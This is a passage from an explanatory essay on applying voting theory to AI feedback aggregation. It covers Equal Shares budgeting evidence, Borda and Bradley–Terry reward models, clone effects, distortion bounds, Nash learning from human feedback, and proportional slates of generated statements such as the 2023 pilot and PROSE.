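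A few cities could be exceptional, so researchers have also applied Equal Shares to ballots from cities that used other rules. In *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, Nelissen (2023) recounted 35 votes. Equal Shares did better on every measure of fairness in the study, but total voter satisfaction was slightly lower. In *Participatory Budgeting*, Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues recounted votes from Pabulib, a public library of ballot data, and judged the outcomes "considerably fairer" than those of the greedy rule. As of its 2026 update, Pabulib has grown to 1,987 files from 30 cities and has a tool that recounts many of them under Equal Shares.

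Whether voters as a whole gain or lose depends partly on the measure. In Wieliczka, the average voter got more projects. In a recount of Warsaw ballots, more voters got at least one project, but slightly less money went to the projects the average voter had chosen. A rule that replaces one expensive project with several cheap ones will look better when analysts count projects than when they count money.

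Many cities divide their budget among districts before the vote so that each area gets something. Faliszewski and colleagues found that a proportional rule often makes this division unnecessary, and that dropping it would increase voters' overall benefit. This matters for AI feedback because Equal Shares does not require anyone to define the groups in advance. Polis scores depend on how the software clusters people, and Community Notes scores depend on a common line of disagreement. Under Equal Shares, people act as a group on a project by voting for it, and the same person can belong to a different group on the next one.

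The benefits also don't seem to depend on using Equal Shares specifically. Under Phragmén's rule, an older method, voters receive virtual money gradually and buy a project as soon as its supporters can afford it. *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (Filos-Ratsikas, Gogulapati and Kalantzis, 2026) compared the average satisfaction each rule guarantees to members of a group with shared preferences. Equal Shares satisfies stronger formal conditions, but the two rules' guarantees were the same up to small constant factors. Tests on real budget data closely matched the theory.

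### Whether voters find the result fair

The AEA RCT Registry, a public register of planned trials, describes an experiment in which students in Zurich voted on city projects using six ballot formats. They then judged simulated outcomes from the greedy rule and from Equal Shares, and found Equal Shares fairer. However, the budgets were hypothetical, and none of the students lost a project they had campaigned for.

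Aarau's evidence comes from a real vote and is less favourable. The city told residents and project proposers that cheaper projects would need fewer votes to win. Afterwards it reported that the method had been hard to explain and understand. In a representative survey, a majority favoured using the method again, with an average of 6.49 on a scale from 1 to 10. Among people who had submitted ideas, 62% rated the voting phase positively, compared with 94% for the submission phase. Their rating of the voting phase also covers a login procedure that the city itself considered inconvenient, so it does not measure opinion of the voting rule alone.

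Winterthur tried to make the result easier to follow by giving participants "voting receipts", which showed how much of each winning project's cost came from individuals and how much from the impact fields. Equal Shares makes such receipts possible because every funded project has identifiable payers. An averaged reward score has no comparable record of individual contributions.

The best ballot format is less settled. The Zurich students preferred formats that let them rank projects or distribute points, but *Participatory Budgeting Designs for the Real World* (2023) found that approving a fixed number of projects gave the best user experience. In the same experiment, greedy outcomes changed considerably with the ballot format and the share of people who voted, whereas Equal Shares outcomes barely changed, even when most people did not vote. That stability would be valuable to an AI developer,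 who gets feedback from a tiny fraction of users. It would not help a group with no annotators, because that group would have no virtual money to spend.

### What could serve as the budget in AI feedback

The idea of proportional influence requires only a shared resource and people with different preferences, but the rule that worked in these cities required much more.

| Condition | City budgets | AI feedback |
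|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Officials approve the projects before the vote | No list exists unless the developer first selects candidates |
| Known costs | Every project has a price | Responses and principles have no price, though a developer can give them all the same one |
| Fixed budget | The city sets aside a sum | Nothing obvious is used up |
| Ballots covering the list | Every voter can choose any project | An annotator usually sees two responses |
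| Commitment to pay | The council undertakes to fund the winners | The developer can retrain or adjust the model after the count |

The ballots make Equal Shares harder to apply to AI feedback than it may seem. The method treats a project that a voter did not choose as one the voter does not support, which is reasonable if the voter has seen the list. An annotator who has compared two responses out of a thousand has expressed no opinion on the other 998, so a developer would need to collect or predict those opinions before running the method.

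Whoever makes the list of options also has power over the result. Aarau received 161 ideas and put 33 to the vote, after rejections, withdrawals and mergers. Equal Shares could be proportional only among those 33. If a developer's own model writes all the candidate responses, annotators can share influence only over the choice among those responses. The last condition, commitment, also raises the question of a council's right to decide, which is separate from whether its rule is proportional.

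The closest substitute for money is a limited number of places on a slate, such as the principles in a constitution or several answers that a user sees side by side. Every place uses the same amount of the budget, so the two versions of Equal Shares give the same result. With five places and ten annotators, each annotator's share is half a place. Four who agree can fill two places and the other six can fill three, whereas a greedy count could give all five to the six. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (2025) extends equal budgets to rankings by having voters spend virtual money on candidates. Researchers have also applied justified representation, a related guarantee for groups that agree, to generated text.

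A slate has two limits. First, if the user sees only one answer, there is only one place, which cannot be divided. Second, principles often interfere with one another, whereas city projects rarely do. For example, a model cannot follow one principle that requires blunt medical warnings and another that requires gentle ones in the same sentence. Two fifths of the principles may therefore have much more or much less than two fifths of the influence on behaviour.

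A developer could also divide probability. If 60% of annotators prefer one style of answer and 40% another, the model could produce them in those proportions. That may suit a request for a poem, but it would be a bad way to choose a drug dose, because if the 40% were mistaken, the model would give a wrong answer four times in ten. Each user also usually sees only one answer, whereas the residents of Wieliczka can visit all 30 projects.

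Weight in the reward behaves least like a budget, though it looks like the easiest option to build. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and the developer gives them rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 to match the groups' sizes. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 1, the finished model gives the majority's answer 55% of the time. If the developer cuts that weight to one twentieth (1/β with β at 20, in the formula given earlier), the figure rises to 98%. The majority can also win the next prompt in the same way, because winning doesn't reduce its weight in the reward. In the worked example, by contrast, B won its place only because the six supporters of A1 and A2 had run out of money.

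A developer could copy that feature by giving a group of annotators that gets its way on one prompt less weight on the others. Researchers have adapted Equal Shares to sets of simultaneous public decisions. Using it for AI training would require a fixed set of prompts and a record of which annotator made each judgment. The proportional guarantee would cover only those prompts, and users will give the finished model many others.

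## Proofs about voting lessons that need a fixed list of options

Equal Shares could guarantee groups of residents their part of a budget because officials had fixed the list of projects before anyone voted. Many theorems about how counting rules behave also assume a fixed list of options and voters who have ranked all of them. In AI training, the options are all possible responses to all possible prompts, and annotators compare only a few. Some of the theorems have to be modified for these conditions, and others no longer hold.

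### The voting rule inside a reward model

For a single prompt, Halpern and colleagues define a response's Borda score as the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a response drawn at random from the comparison pool. Their theorem assumes that the developer knows these probabilities exactly, as if from unlimited comparisons, and that the reward model can give each response any score. A Bradley–Terry reward model then ranks responses in the same order as their Borda scores. They trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments.

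Once training has minimised the penalty, no small change to any score can reduce it further. The proof shows that each response's predicted win rate, averaged over the pool, must then equal its actual win rate, which is its Borda score. All responses face the same pool, and a higher reward score raises the predicted win rate against every opponent. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward score.

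If the developer first takes a majority vote on each pair, the ranking follows the Copeland rule instead, which scores each response by how many of those votes it wins.

Both rules depend on which options are in the pool. Election authorities publish the list of candidates and anyone can object to it, but the pool in training is usually a sample of a language model's outputs.

### Clones

Suppose 60 voters prefer answer X to answer Y and 40 prefer Y to X, so X wins. Someone then adds Y′, a near-copy of Y that every voter ranks just below Y. The 60 voters now rank the answers X, Y, Y′, and the 40 rank them Y, Y′, X. An answer earns one point each time a voter ranks it above another answer.

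| Answer | Borda points before | Borda points after |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 120 |
| Y | 40 | 140 |
| Y′ | – | 40 |

Y now wins, although no voter has changed their mind about X and Y. The new answer adds 100 points to Y's score, because all the voters rank Y above it, but only 60 points to X's. Voting theorists call such near-identical options clones.

A reward model trained on these votes would make the same switch. If annotators compare every pair equally often, X goes from 0.41 points ahead of Y to about 0.3 points behind. Suppose the starting model gives X half the time, and Y and Y′ a quarter of the time each. With the drift setting β at 5, X makes up 30% of the finished model's answers, compared with 88% without Y′.

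This reversal requires voters to agree that Y′ is slightly worse. If they tossed a coin to choose between the two, Y and Y′ would each get 90 points and X would still win. But indistinguishable clones can still change the result when the pool contains a third distinct answer. Suppose 40 voters rank A, C, B, 50 rank B, A, C, and 10 rank B, C, A. A beats B by 130 points to 120. With three indistinguishable copies of B, each copy gets 220 points and A gets 210.

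Taking majority labels first would protect X in the first example, since X beats both Y and Y′ by 60 to 40, but it does not protect against clones in general. If one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, all three answers tie under Copeland with one win each. Adding a clone of B, ranked just below B, gives A and B a second win but leaves C with one.

Changing the voting rule cannot make the rest of the pool irrelevant. Conitzer and colleagues cite a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 about rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a complete collective ranking and respect unanimous preferences. Unless such a rule always follows a single voter's preferences, its ranking of two options will sometimes depend on how voters rank the others. Immunity to clones is a narrower requirement, and some voting rules meet it.

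Clones are hard to avoid in generated text. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few meanings and styles, so the same answer appears in many paraphrases, orders and lengths. The number of versions depends on how the developer sampled the model and need not reflect anyone's preferences. Software can remove exact copies, but near-copies are harder to define. Officials in Aarau could merge similar proposals by hand because they had only 161 ideas to read.

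Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward learning is not robust to near-copies of responses. Their remedy places responses in a mathematical space where similar texts are close together. Each response gets a weight equal to the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the pool, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. In their example, three responses at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third gives the pair a combined weight of 0.42 and leaves the others with 0.34 and 0.24, so the near-copy takes most of its weight from the response it resembles.

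The guarantee is that a sufficiently close copy will change the existing rewards by no more than any tolerance the developer chooses. It requires data that match the true win rates for every pair, but a new response may appear in only one comparison. It also requires people's valuations to change smoothly with distance in the space. A medical answer and the same answer with the word "not" inserted may be close as texts, but annotators would value them very differently. Halpern and colleagues point out that the developer must still decide when two responses count as close.

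Procaccia and colleagues tested the remedy on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. Romance had the highest average reward under the standard method, but art did after the team added clones. The weighted method's average rewards stayed roughly the same. This is one artificial example, and the team draws no conclusion about how common clones are in real training data.

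### Borda compared with bridging

Borda tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable over answers with passionate supporters and opponents. Halpern and colleagues cite the classic complaint that this rewards blandness. Bridging also favours broad approval, but it counts approval across groups rather than individual people, so it can choose a different answer from Borda. Ordinary reward models therefore do not already do bridging.

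Suppose 80 people rank three answers A, B, C, and 20 people rank them B, C, A. Everyone approves of their top two. A wins under Borda, with 160 points to B's 120, although the smaller group ranks A last. Multiplying the two groups' approval rates, as Polis does, gives B the highest score, because everyone approves of B and nobody in the smaller group approves of A. If the groups were equal in size, Borda would also choose B, by 150 points to 100. In this example, the two methods choose different answers once the larger group has more than two thirds of the people.

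Borda and multiplying the groups' win rates can favor different answers even when the groups are equal, because Borda adds up support, so strong support in one group can make up for rejection in the other. If answer D wins all its comparisons in one group and 30% in the other, while answer E wins 60% in both, Borda ranks D ahead, with an average of 65% to E's 60%. Multiplying the win rates puts E ahead, by 0.36 to 0.30.

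Borda scores are also purely relative. An answer that every group dislikes can still come first if its rivals are worse, whereas approval rates would show that no answer was acceptable. Adding copies of a rival also changes Borda scores, but it doesn't change the votes already cast on a Polis statement. Borda's advantage is that it works with anonymous comparisons, which are not enough for bridging.

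### Unanimity under a limited reward model

The Borda theorem assumes that each response can have its own independent score. A real reward model computes all scores from one set of parameters, which allows it to score responses that nobody has compared. Because the scores share parameters, a change that improves one score also alters others.

One property that can fail is unanimity, the requirement that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response must score higher. Every standard voting rule meets this requirement, and so does an idealised Bradley–Terry model. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features can violate unanimity when developers fit them with Bradley–Terry or any of a broad family of similar training penalties.

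For example, suppose a reward model has only two features, detail and caution. Sixty annotators value each point of detail at 3 and each point of caution at −1. The other 40 value detail at −1 and caution at 1. Each annotator compares all pairs of the following four answers and chooses the one they value more from each pair.

| Answer | Detail | Caution | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
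| O | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| R | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

All 100 annotators prefer R to O. But most of the pairs include P or Q, and on those the 60 annotators who like detail and dislike caution outvote the other 40. The best-fitting weights are about 0.32 for detail and −0.29 for caution, which give O a score of 0 and R a score of about −0.003, so O ranks above R. The unanimous comparison has little effect on the fit because R and O are so similar. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the general proof also uses a unanimous preference between two nearly identical options.

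The same models can violate pairwise majority consistency. When the head-to-head majorities form a consistent ranking that the model can express, this condition requires the model to return that ranking. Halpern and colleagues report that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), by Hollender and Kraiczy, extends the unanimity failure to more flexible classes of reward model.

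These proofs show that failures can occur, but not how often. The reversal in the example is tiny, and real annotators rarely all agree. Still, a developer cannot infer that a trained reward model satisfies unanimity just because Borda does.

### What one comparison per person cannot reveal

Theorems about full ballots also assume far more information about each voter than a typical annotator provides. Suppose answer A wins 60% of its comparisons with answer B, and each annotator makes just one comparison. Everyone might slightly prefer A, by 0.41 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. Or 70% of annotators might prefer A by 1.8 points and choose it six times in seven, while the other 30% prefer B by 10 points and almost never choose A. Both populations produce a 60% win rate, but in the second the average preference is about 1.7 points in B's favour.

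Adding more annotators would not resolve this ambiguity. Procaccia and colleagues prove that any method can learn rewards arbitrarily far from the annotators' average, even with two annotators, two responses and perfectly measured win rates.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the harm this can do. They assume each person's utility, or benefit, from a response is between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people could get as little as half the available benefit.

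The results depend on how reliably people choose the response that benefits them more. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility, multiplied by a sharpness η, in place of the difference in reward scores. At η = 5, a person chooses a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of cases, and one worth 0.6 over one worth 0.4 in 73%. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

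(η / 2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

when there are many responses. At η = 5 this is about 2.5. To see where the loss comes from, suppose that about 20 people in 100 get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other. The remaining 80 get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. A minority with strong preferences and a majority with weak ones then cancel out, so every answer wins half its comparisons against every other. A's average utility is 0.20 and each rival's is 0.08, but the data contain no sign that A is different.

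Without a limit on drift from the starting model, RLHF selects the Borda winner, whose distortion is at most the square of the formula above, or 6.4 at η = 5. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which, with such a limit, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with η. In these cases, annotators mostly compare A and B with a third answer, C, and seldom compare A with B, so the reward model fits the comparisons with C well and the relative scores of A and B badly. If the starting model almost never produces C and the drift limit keeps C rare, the choice is between A and B, and the finished model can end up producing the much worse one. Filling the pool with copies of C would have the same effect, so clones can reduce welfare as well as change the winner.

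The exponential result is a worst case, and whether it describes actual training is disputed. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the scores can become. It focuses on the mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the starting model produces. The paper's subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", and its co-author Haghtalab also worked on the original result.

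Asking each annotator for slightly more can recover some of the missing information. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population. Asking people to choose the best of three responses has a similar benefit, and the time someone takes to decide may indicate how strongly they feel. A developer who knows the mix of preferences can pursue goals other than the highest average, such as avoiding outcomes that are very bad for some people. A single comparison per person leaves too much ambiguity to support those goals.

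### Learning directly from pairwise preferences

Some methods do not reduce the comparisons to a single score per response. Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy produces a response, and its payoff is the probability that a random annotator prefers that response to the other policy's. The method looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

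For one prompt with a fixed list of responses and no drift penalty, the result is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. If some response beats every other by majority, the lottery always chooses it. If the majorities form a cycle, the lottery spreads its probability over the responses in the cycle. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, each has a one-third chance of being chosen.

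Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. This holds regardless of which pairs annotators compare, what the starting model is, and how tight the limit on drift is. In the C example, the policy has to do well against every policy it could have become, including the best one, so the shortage of comparisons between A and B does less damage.

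Nash learning handles clones better than Borda does, but not perfectly. In the example with X, Y and Y′, it would keep X. Halpern and colleagues report that exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries, but that near-copies can, however close they are. For open-ended text, developers also cannot calculate the solution exactly. They approximate it by training the model against its own earlier versions, which may not reach the solution the theorem describes.

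A good average also doesn't protect each group. With no drift penalty, Nash learning would give all users X even though 40 in 100 prefer Y. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a version that considers each user's groups and can give different users different mixes of responses. From one comparison per person, it approaches the same optimal bound for every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, its distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

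That experiment had a closed list of four options, and the theorem also covers one prompt with a fixed number of responses. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy rises with the length of the list. If the developer draws pairs at random, it grows with the number of possible pairs, which is six for four coffees and 499,500 for a thousand responses. Choosing pairs based on the responses the current model is likely to produce reduces these factors to 3 and 999, but the guarantee would still be unattainable for an effectively unlimited set of responses. The method also needs information about a user's groups when it responds, which an account-based service might have and an anonymous one would not.

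### Choosing a rule and testing for its properties

A city can choose a voting rule for its proven properties because the proofs apply directly to the city's ballot. A developer aggregating AI feedback can't rely on such proofs in the same way. The developer might choose Bradley–Terry training because Borda respects unanimity, then lose that property by using a reward model with shared parameters. Or they might choose Nash learning because maximal lotteries ignore exact clones, then train on paraphrases, which are not exact clones.

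Developers can still use voting theory's practice of stating which properties an outcome should have and checking whether it has them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes the theory's formal conditions as a "specification language" for designing learned systems and an "audit vocabulary" for examining them. A developer could add paraphrases of some responses to the comparison pool, retrain the reward model and measure how much the other responses' scores change. A developer could also collect several judgments on each of a set of pairs and count how often the reward model prefers the response that every judge rejected. Neither test requires a complete list of options, but both require more judgments or more computing.

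Researchers have begun to design methods around such measurements. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm for fitting feature weights that produces fewer violations of unanimity and pairwise majority consistency than the standard Bradley–Terry fit. The algorithm works with incomplete preferences and with majorities that form cycles. It is not guaranteed to eliminate violations, so the claim is weaker than a voting theorem, but a developer can check it on real data.

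Tests can miss failures that a proof would rule out. An and Du give an example from auctions, where researchers train neural networks to set prices and penalise them if a bidder could gain by lying. Some of these networks appeared during training to leave no profitable lies because the software searching for them was too weak, and a stronger search found some. A clone test has the same limitation because a reward model may be stable when one language model writes the paraphrases and unstable when another does.

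## Proofs and pilots of proportional representation for generated text and reward models

Researchers have tried to give people who provide AI feedback the kind of proportional guarantee that Equal Shares gives city voters, but without a fixed list of options. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write the options and predict how people would vote on them. Other researchers still use the usual comparisons of responses, but train several reward models instead of one, or train a single model to vary its answers in proportion to annotators' preferences.

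### What 20 people out of 100 can claim

Most of this work builds on justified representation, a condition that voting theorists developed for electing committees. Suppose that 100 participants each approve some statements, and the organisers will publish five. That is one statement for every 20 people, so any 20 who all approve the same statement have a claim to be represented. The five statements satisfy justified representation if at least one member of every such group approves at least one of them.

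The condition is weak in two ways. A group of exactly 20 loses its claim as soon as one member approves something on the slate, even if the other 19 approve nothing on it. Large groups are guaranteed no more than small ones. If 60 people approve only statements X1, X2 and X3, and the other 40 approve only Y1 and Y2, a slate of X1, Y1 and three statements that nobody approves would pass.

Extended justified representation corrects the second weakness. If any 40 people agree on two statements, at least one of them must approve at least two statements on the slate. If any 60 agree on three, at least one of them must approve at least three, and so on. In the example, only the slate of X1, X2, X3, Y1 and Y2 passes.

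Fish and colleagues also use balanced justified representation, a version that works with ratings instead of yes-or-no approval. It assigns each participant to one statement, with 20 participants per statement. The slate passes if at least one such assignment leaves no group of 20 who would all rate another statement at 5 or above while each rates their assigned statement below 5. The same assignment must also pass this test at every other rating level.

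If 80 people hold one opinion and 20 hold the opposite, the balanced version gives the larger group four of the five statements, because each statement can represent only 20 people. Ordinary justified representation would also accept one statement for the 80 and four for the 20. The balanced and extended versions each accept some slates that the other rejects, so neither is stronger than the other.

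### When people have voted on only some statements

These definitions assume that the organiser knows everyone's opinion of every statement, but in Polis the organiser does not. Fish and colleagues describe how Daniel Halpern and co-authors (2023) treated choosing Polis statements as a committee election in which the organiser sees only part of each ballot.

Missing votes can make it impossible to tell a fair slate from an unfair one. Suppose half of the people who saw statement A approved it, half of those who saw statement B approved it, and nobody saw both. If the same people like both statements, publishing A and B together leaves half of the participants without a statement they like, but if different halves like them, everyone gets one. The recorded votes fit both possibilities equally well, and more votes from people who see only one of the statements would not help.

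An organiser who controls which statements people see can do better. One approach is to build the slate one statement at a time, asking participants about the statements already chosen and then showing each remaining candidate to a random sample of those who approve none of the chosen ones. With 1,000 votes per candidate, the estimated approval rate will usually be within about three percentage points of the true one. The guarantee then covers groups slightly larger than a fifth of the participants and has a small chance of failing. Halpern's doctoral thesis, *New Paradigms in Social Choice* (2025), develops algorithms that choose what to ask people who can judge only a tiny part of a large set of options. Some of these algorithms have provable guarantees. An AI developer is well placed to use such methods because it can assign items to annotators, but the methods can represent people only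 through options that someone has already written.

### Using a language model to write the options

Fish and colleagues remove that restriction by giving a language model two jobs. It predicts how much a particular participant would agree with any statement, using what the participant has written and rated. It also writes new statements for a given group. An algorithm combines the two, and with 100 participants and five places it works as follows:

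1. Ask the model for the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the participants is as high as possible.
2. Put the statement on the slate and assign it to the 20 participants with the highest predicted ratings for it.
3. Set those 20 people aside and repeat with the remaining 80, then 60, 40 and 20.

The 20th-highest rating is the right target because a statement has to satisfy only 20 people. The other participants' opinions don't count until later rounds.

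If the model performs both jobs perfectly, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation. Suppose it did not, and 20 people would all rate some other statement 5 or above but their assigned statements below 5. At the start of the round in which the algorithm set aside the first of these people, all 20 were still available. A statement with at least 20 ratings of 5 or above therefore existed, and the model must have found one at least as good. Everyone assigned in that round then rated their statement 5 or above, which contradicts the assumption that the first person rated it lower. The proof does not refer to a list of options, so the guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write.

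The first job is much easier to test than the second. An experimenter can compare predictions with real votes, but nobody can search all possible statements to check that the model has found the best one.

The model must also take account of everyone at once. Fish and colleagues prove that, with 100 people and five places, no procedure that shows the model at most 40 people at a time can guarantee extended justified representation, however many queries it makes. A simple procedure can guarantee the basic version with groups of 20, but it would have to try all of the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible groups. These results rely on artificial populations in which every possible group has a statement that appeals to its members and to nobody else. If opinions have more structure, random samples of participants are enough. The necessary sample size does not grow with the population, but it grows steeply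 with the number of statements.

In early tests on three sets of online comments, GPT-4 predicted whether a person would approve a statement with average accuracy between 57% and 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. On a Polis conversation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, accuracy rose from 57% to 72% when the model received more of each person's comments and votes. GPT-4's new statements often had more predicted support than any the participants had written. But the procedure for extended justified representation also requires the model to avoid statements already on the slate, and GPT-4 tended to return near-copies of them.

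### The 2023 pilot

In November 2023, Fish and colleagues tried the process on the question of how far chatbots should personalise their answers. OpenAI funded the work through its Democratic Inputs to AI grant programme. The team recruited 100 US residents from an online panel, balanced by age, gender and race. Participants read background material, answered four open questions about the rules they wanted and the arguments for and against them, and rated six example statements.

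When GPT-4 was given a single prompt, its output changed with the wording and the order of the participants, and statements for large groups tended to be bland. The team therefore had GPT-4 write several candidate statements for each place, some for all the remaining participants and some for small clusters with similar opinions, and used predicted ratings to choose among them. Four of the five winning statements were written for clusters.

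The slate called for user control over personalisation, a choice about whether the chatbot remembers a user's data, data security, avoiding false information, and consent to data collection. A new sample of 100 people then rated the five statements, and the team matched 20 people to each statement to get the best overall fit. Seven of the 100 felt relatively badly represented by their statement. Four of them did not trust companies to respect privacy choices or keep data safe, while the other three thought the benefits of including all the data outweighed the privacy risks. Neither group was close to the 20 people needed to claim a statement.

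This is a good result for a first trial, and the ratings came from people whose views had not shaped the slate. But the team used the same ratings for the matching and for the reported result, which makes the fit look somewhat better than it would if the assignment had been made in advance. The slate was also repetitive, with four of the five statements stressing privacy. That may accurately reflect 100 people's priorities, since the balanced version gives a widespread concern several places. But a developer who used the slate as a constitution would get only two or three distinct principles.

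In a later pilot on abortion policy, the team compared the generated slate with a baseline. They looked for groups of people who would all give the same statement from the other slate the top rating but rated their own assigned statement lower. For the generated slate, the largest such group had five members, who favoured a statement that abortion should be a crime in all cases. For the baseline, there were two groups of nine, each favouring a different statement. This test compared each slate with only a handful of alternatives. Fish and colleagues suggest a stricter check for important decisions, in which participants also vote on one another's statements and the organisers adopt the slate only if none of those statements reveals a violation.

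### How the guarantee weakens when the model is wrong

The original proof gives no protection if the model makes mistakes. A successor with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), proves a guarantee that weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. It also replaces the fixed number of statements with a budget of words. With 80 participants and 160 words, each participant controls two words, so a group of 20 can claim a statement of 40 words.

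Their theorem allows for four kinds of error. Predicted ratings may be wrong by up to β points. Compared with the best possible statement, a generated one may attract only a fraction γ of the supporters, at a rating up to δ points lower. The model may also overlook statements close to the word limit and search only up to a fraction μ of it. The guarantee then changes in two ways:

- a group must be 1/(γμ) times as large to have a claim;
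- its members must rate their assigned statements more than 2β + δ points below the level at which they would all rate the alternative.

In the earlier case of 100 people and five equally long statements, rated from 1 to 6, a claim needs 25 people instead of 20 if predictions are never more than one point out, generated statements attract at least 80% of the best possible support, and there are no other errors. Those people must also rate the alternative more than two points above their own statement. If predictions can be two points out, the guarantee protects only people who would give the alternative a 6 and their own statement a 1, and if predictions can be three points out, it protects nobody.

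Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can reduce the loss of 2β + δ in the ratings. The limit β has to hold for every participant and every statement, so a model that predicts well on average but makes large errors for a few people does not meet it. These are worst-case results, and in simulations with random errors the algorithm did considerably better than the theorem guarantees.

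The team built a working version called PROSE on GPT-4o and tested it on patients' reviews of medicines and on comments from the Bowling Green conversation. The table compares it with two simpler methods. One groups similar participants and writes a statement for each group. The other gives GPT-4o all the comments in a single prompt and asks for a proportional slate. The first number in each cell is the average rating, on a scale of 1 to 6, of the statement assigned to each person. The second is the share of 100 test statements that revealed a violation.

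| Data | People | PROSE | Clustering | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control reviews, all ratings equally common | 80 | 3.42; 19% | 3.14; 30% | 2.76; 65% |
| Birth control reviews, only extreme and middle ratings | 80 | 3.87; 14% | 3.28; 23% | 3.10; 36% |
| Obesity drug reviews | 80 | 3.39; 10% | 3.02; 17% | 2.75; 39% |
| Bowling Green comments | 41 | 3.54; 5% | 2.79; 37% | 3.06; 13% |

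PROSE did best on all four data sets, and developers can't count on getting a proportional summary just by asking a model for one. But the people in the data didn't rate these slates themselves. GPT-4o rated them on their behalf, using a more elaborate prompt than the one PROSE used to predict ratings. Boehmer and colleagues report that the ratings from the two prompts had a fairly low correlation. This makes it less likely that PROSE did best by optimizing for the ratings used to judge it, but it also means that at least one of the prompts measures people's opinions poorly. The 2023 pilot is smaller but provides better evidence of whether people feel represented.

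### One model that varies its answers

A slate of statements still has to influence a model's behaviour, and other researchers have tried to build proportionality into the training. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) begins with an example in which 51% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. Standard training without a drift penalty then produces A every time, and so does Nash learning. If two in every hundred annotators switch their preference from A to B, both methods produce B every time.

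Kim and colleagues call a method population-proportional if the model gives each answer with a probability of at least α times the share of annotators who rank it first. When α is 1, the probabilities match the shares. When α is 0.5, an answer that 40% of annotators rank first must appear at least 20% of the time. The near-tie shows that standard training and Nash learning fail for every α above zero.

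Choosing an annotator at random and giving that person's favourite answer would achieve an α of 1. But pairwise comparisons do not reveal people's favourites. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so the comparison data are identical, even though the favourites are A and C in the first population and B and C in the second.

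Kim and colleagues' method first works out which first-choice shares are consistent with the comparisons, then gives the answers probabilities close to those shares. Everyone who ranks an answer first also prefers it to each rival, so an answer's first-choice share cannot exceed its lowest win rate, which is 50% in the example. A model that gives each of the three answers a probability of one third therefore gives every group at least two thirds of its proportional share, whichever population is the real one. Kim and colleagues tested the method on recommendation tasks and language models, and report that it was effective in both.

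They also limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. For instance, a method could satisfy the limit by capping the probability of a group's favourite at 0.2 plus 0.8 times the group's share of the annotators. A tenth of the annotators could then raise their favourite's probability to at most 0.28, however they filled in their comparisons. Under standard training, a much smaller group could tip a near-tie and move its favourite from never appearing to always appearing.

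This form of proportionality counts only first choices. In the first population above, B is everyone's second choice and might be a compromise both halves could accept. A bridging rule might well choose B, but a rule that follows a randomly chosen annotator would never produce it.

### Several reward models instead of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) keep more of people's rankings by training a set of reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every two responses to a prompt, the share of reward models that prefer the first equals the share of annotators who do. The models can have different weights in this share. The calibration error is the squared gap between the two shares, averaged over prompts and pairs of responses.

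A small set of reward models can approximate the share of annotators who prefer each response. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators into k reward models, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k). Five models would typically miss the true share by up to about 22 percentage points, 25 models by up to 10, and 100 models by up to 5, regardless of the number of annotators. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, but they also show that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable, even for a single prompt with known win rates. They instead train the models one after another, each on the error left by the earlier ones. In their experiments, these sets had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward model. That is a modest standard, because a single model always ranks one response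 above the other and so treats a 70–30 split as 100–0.

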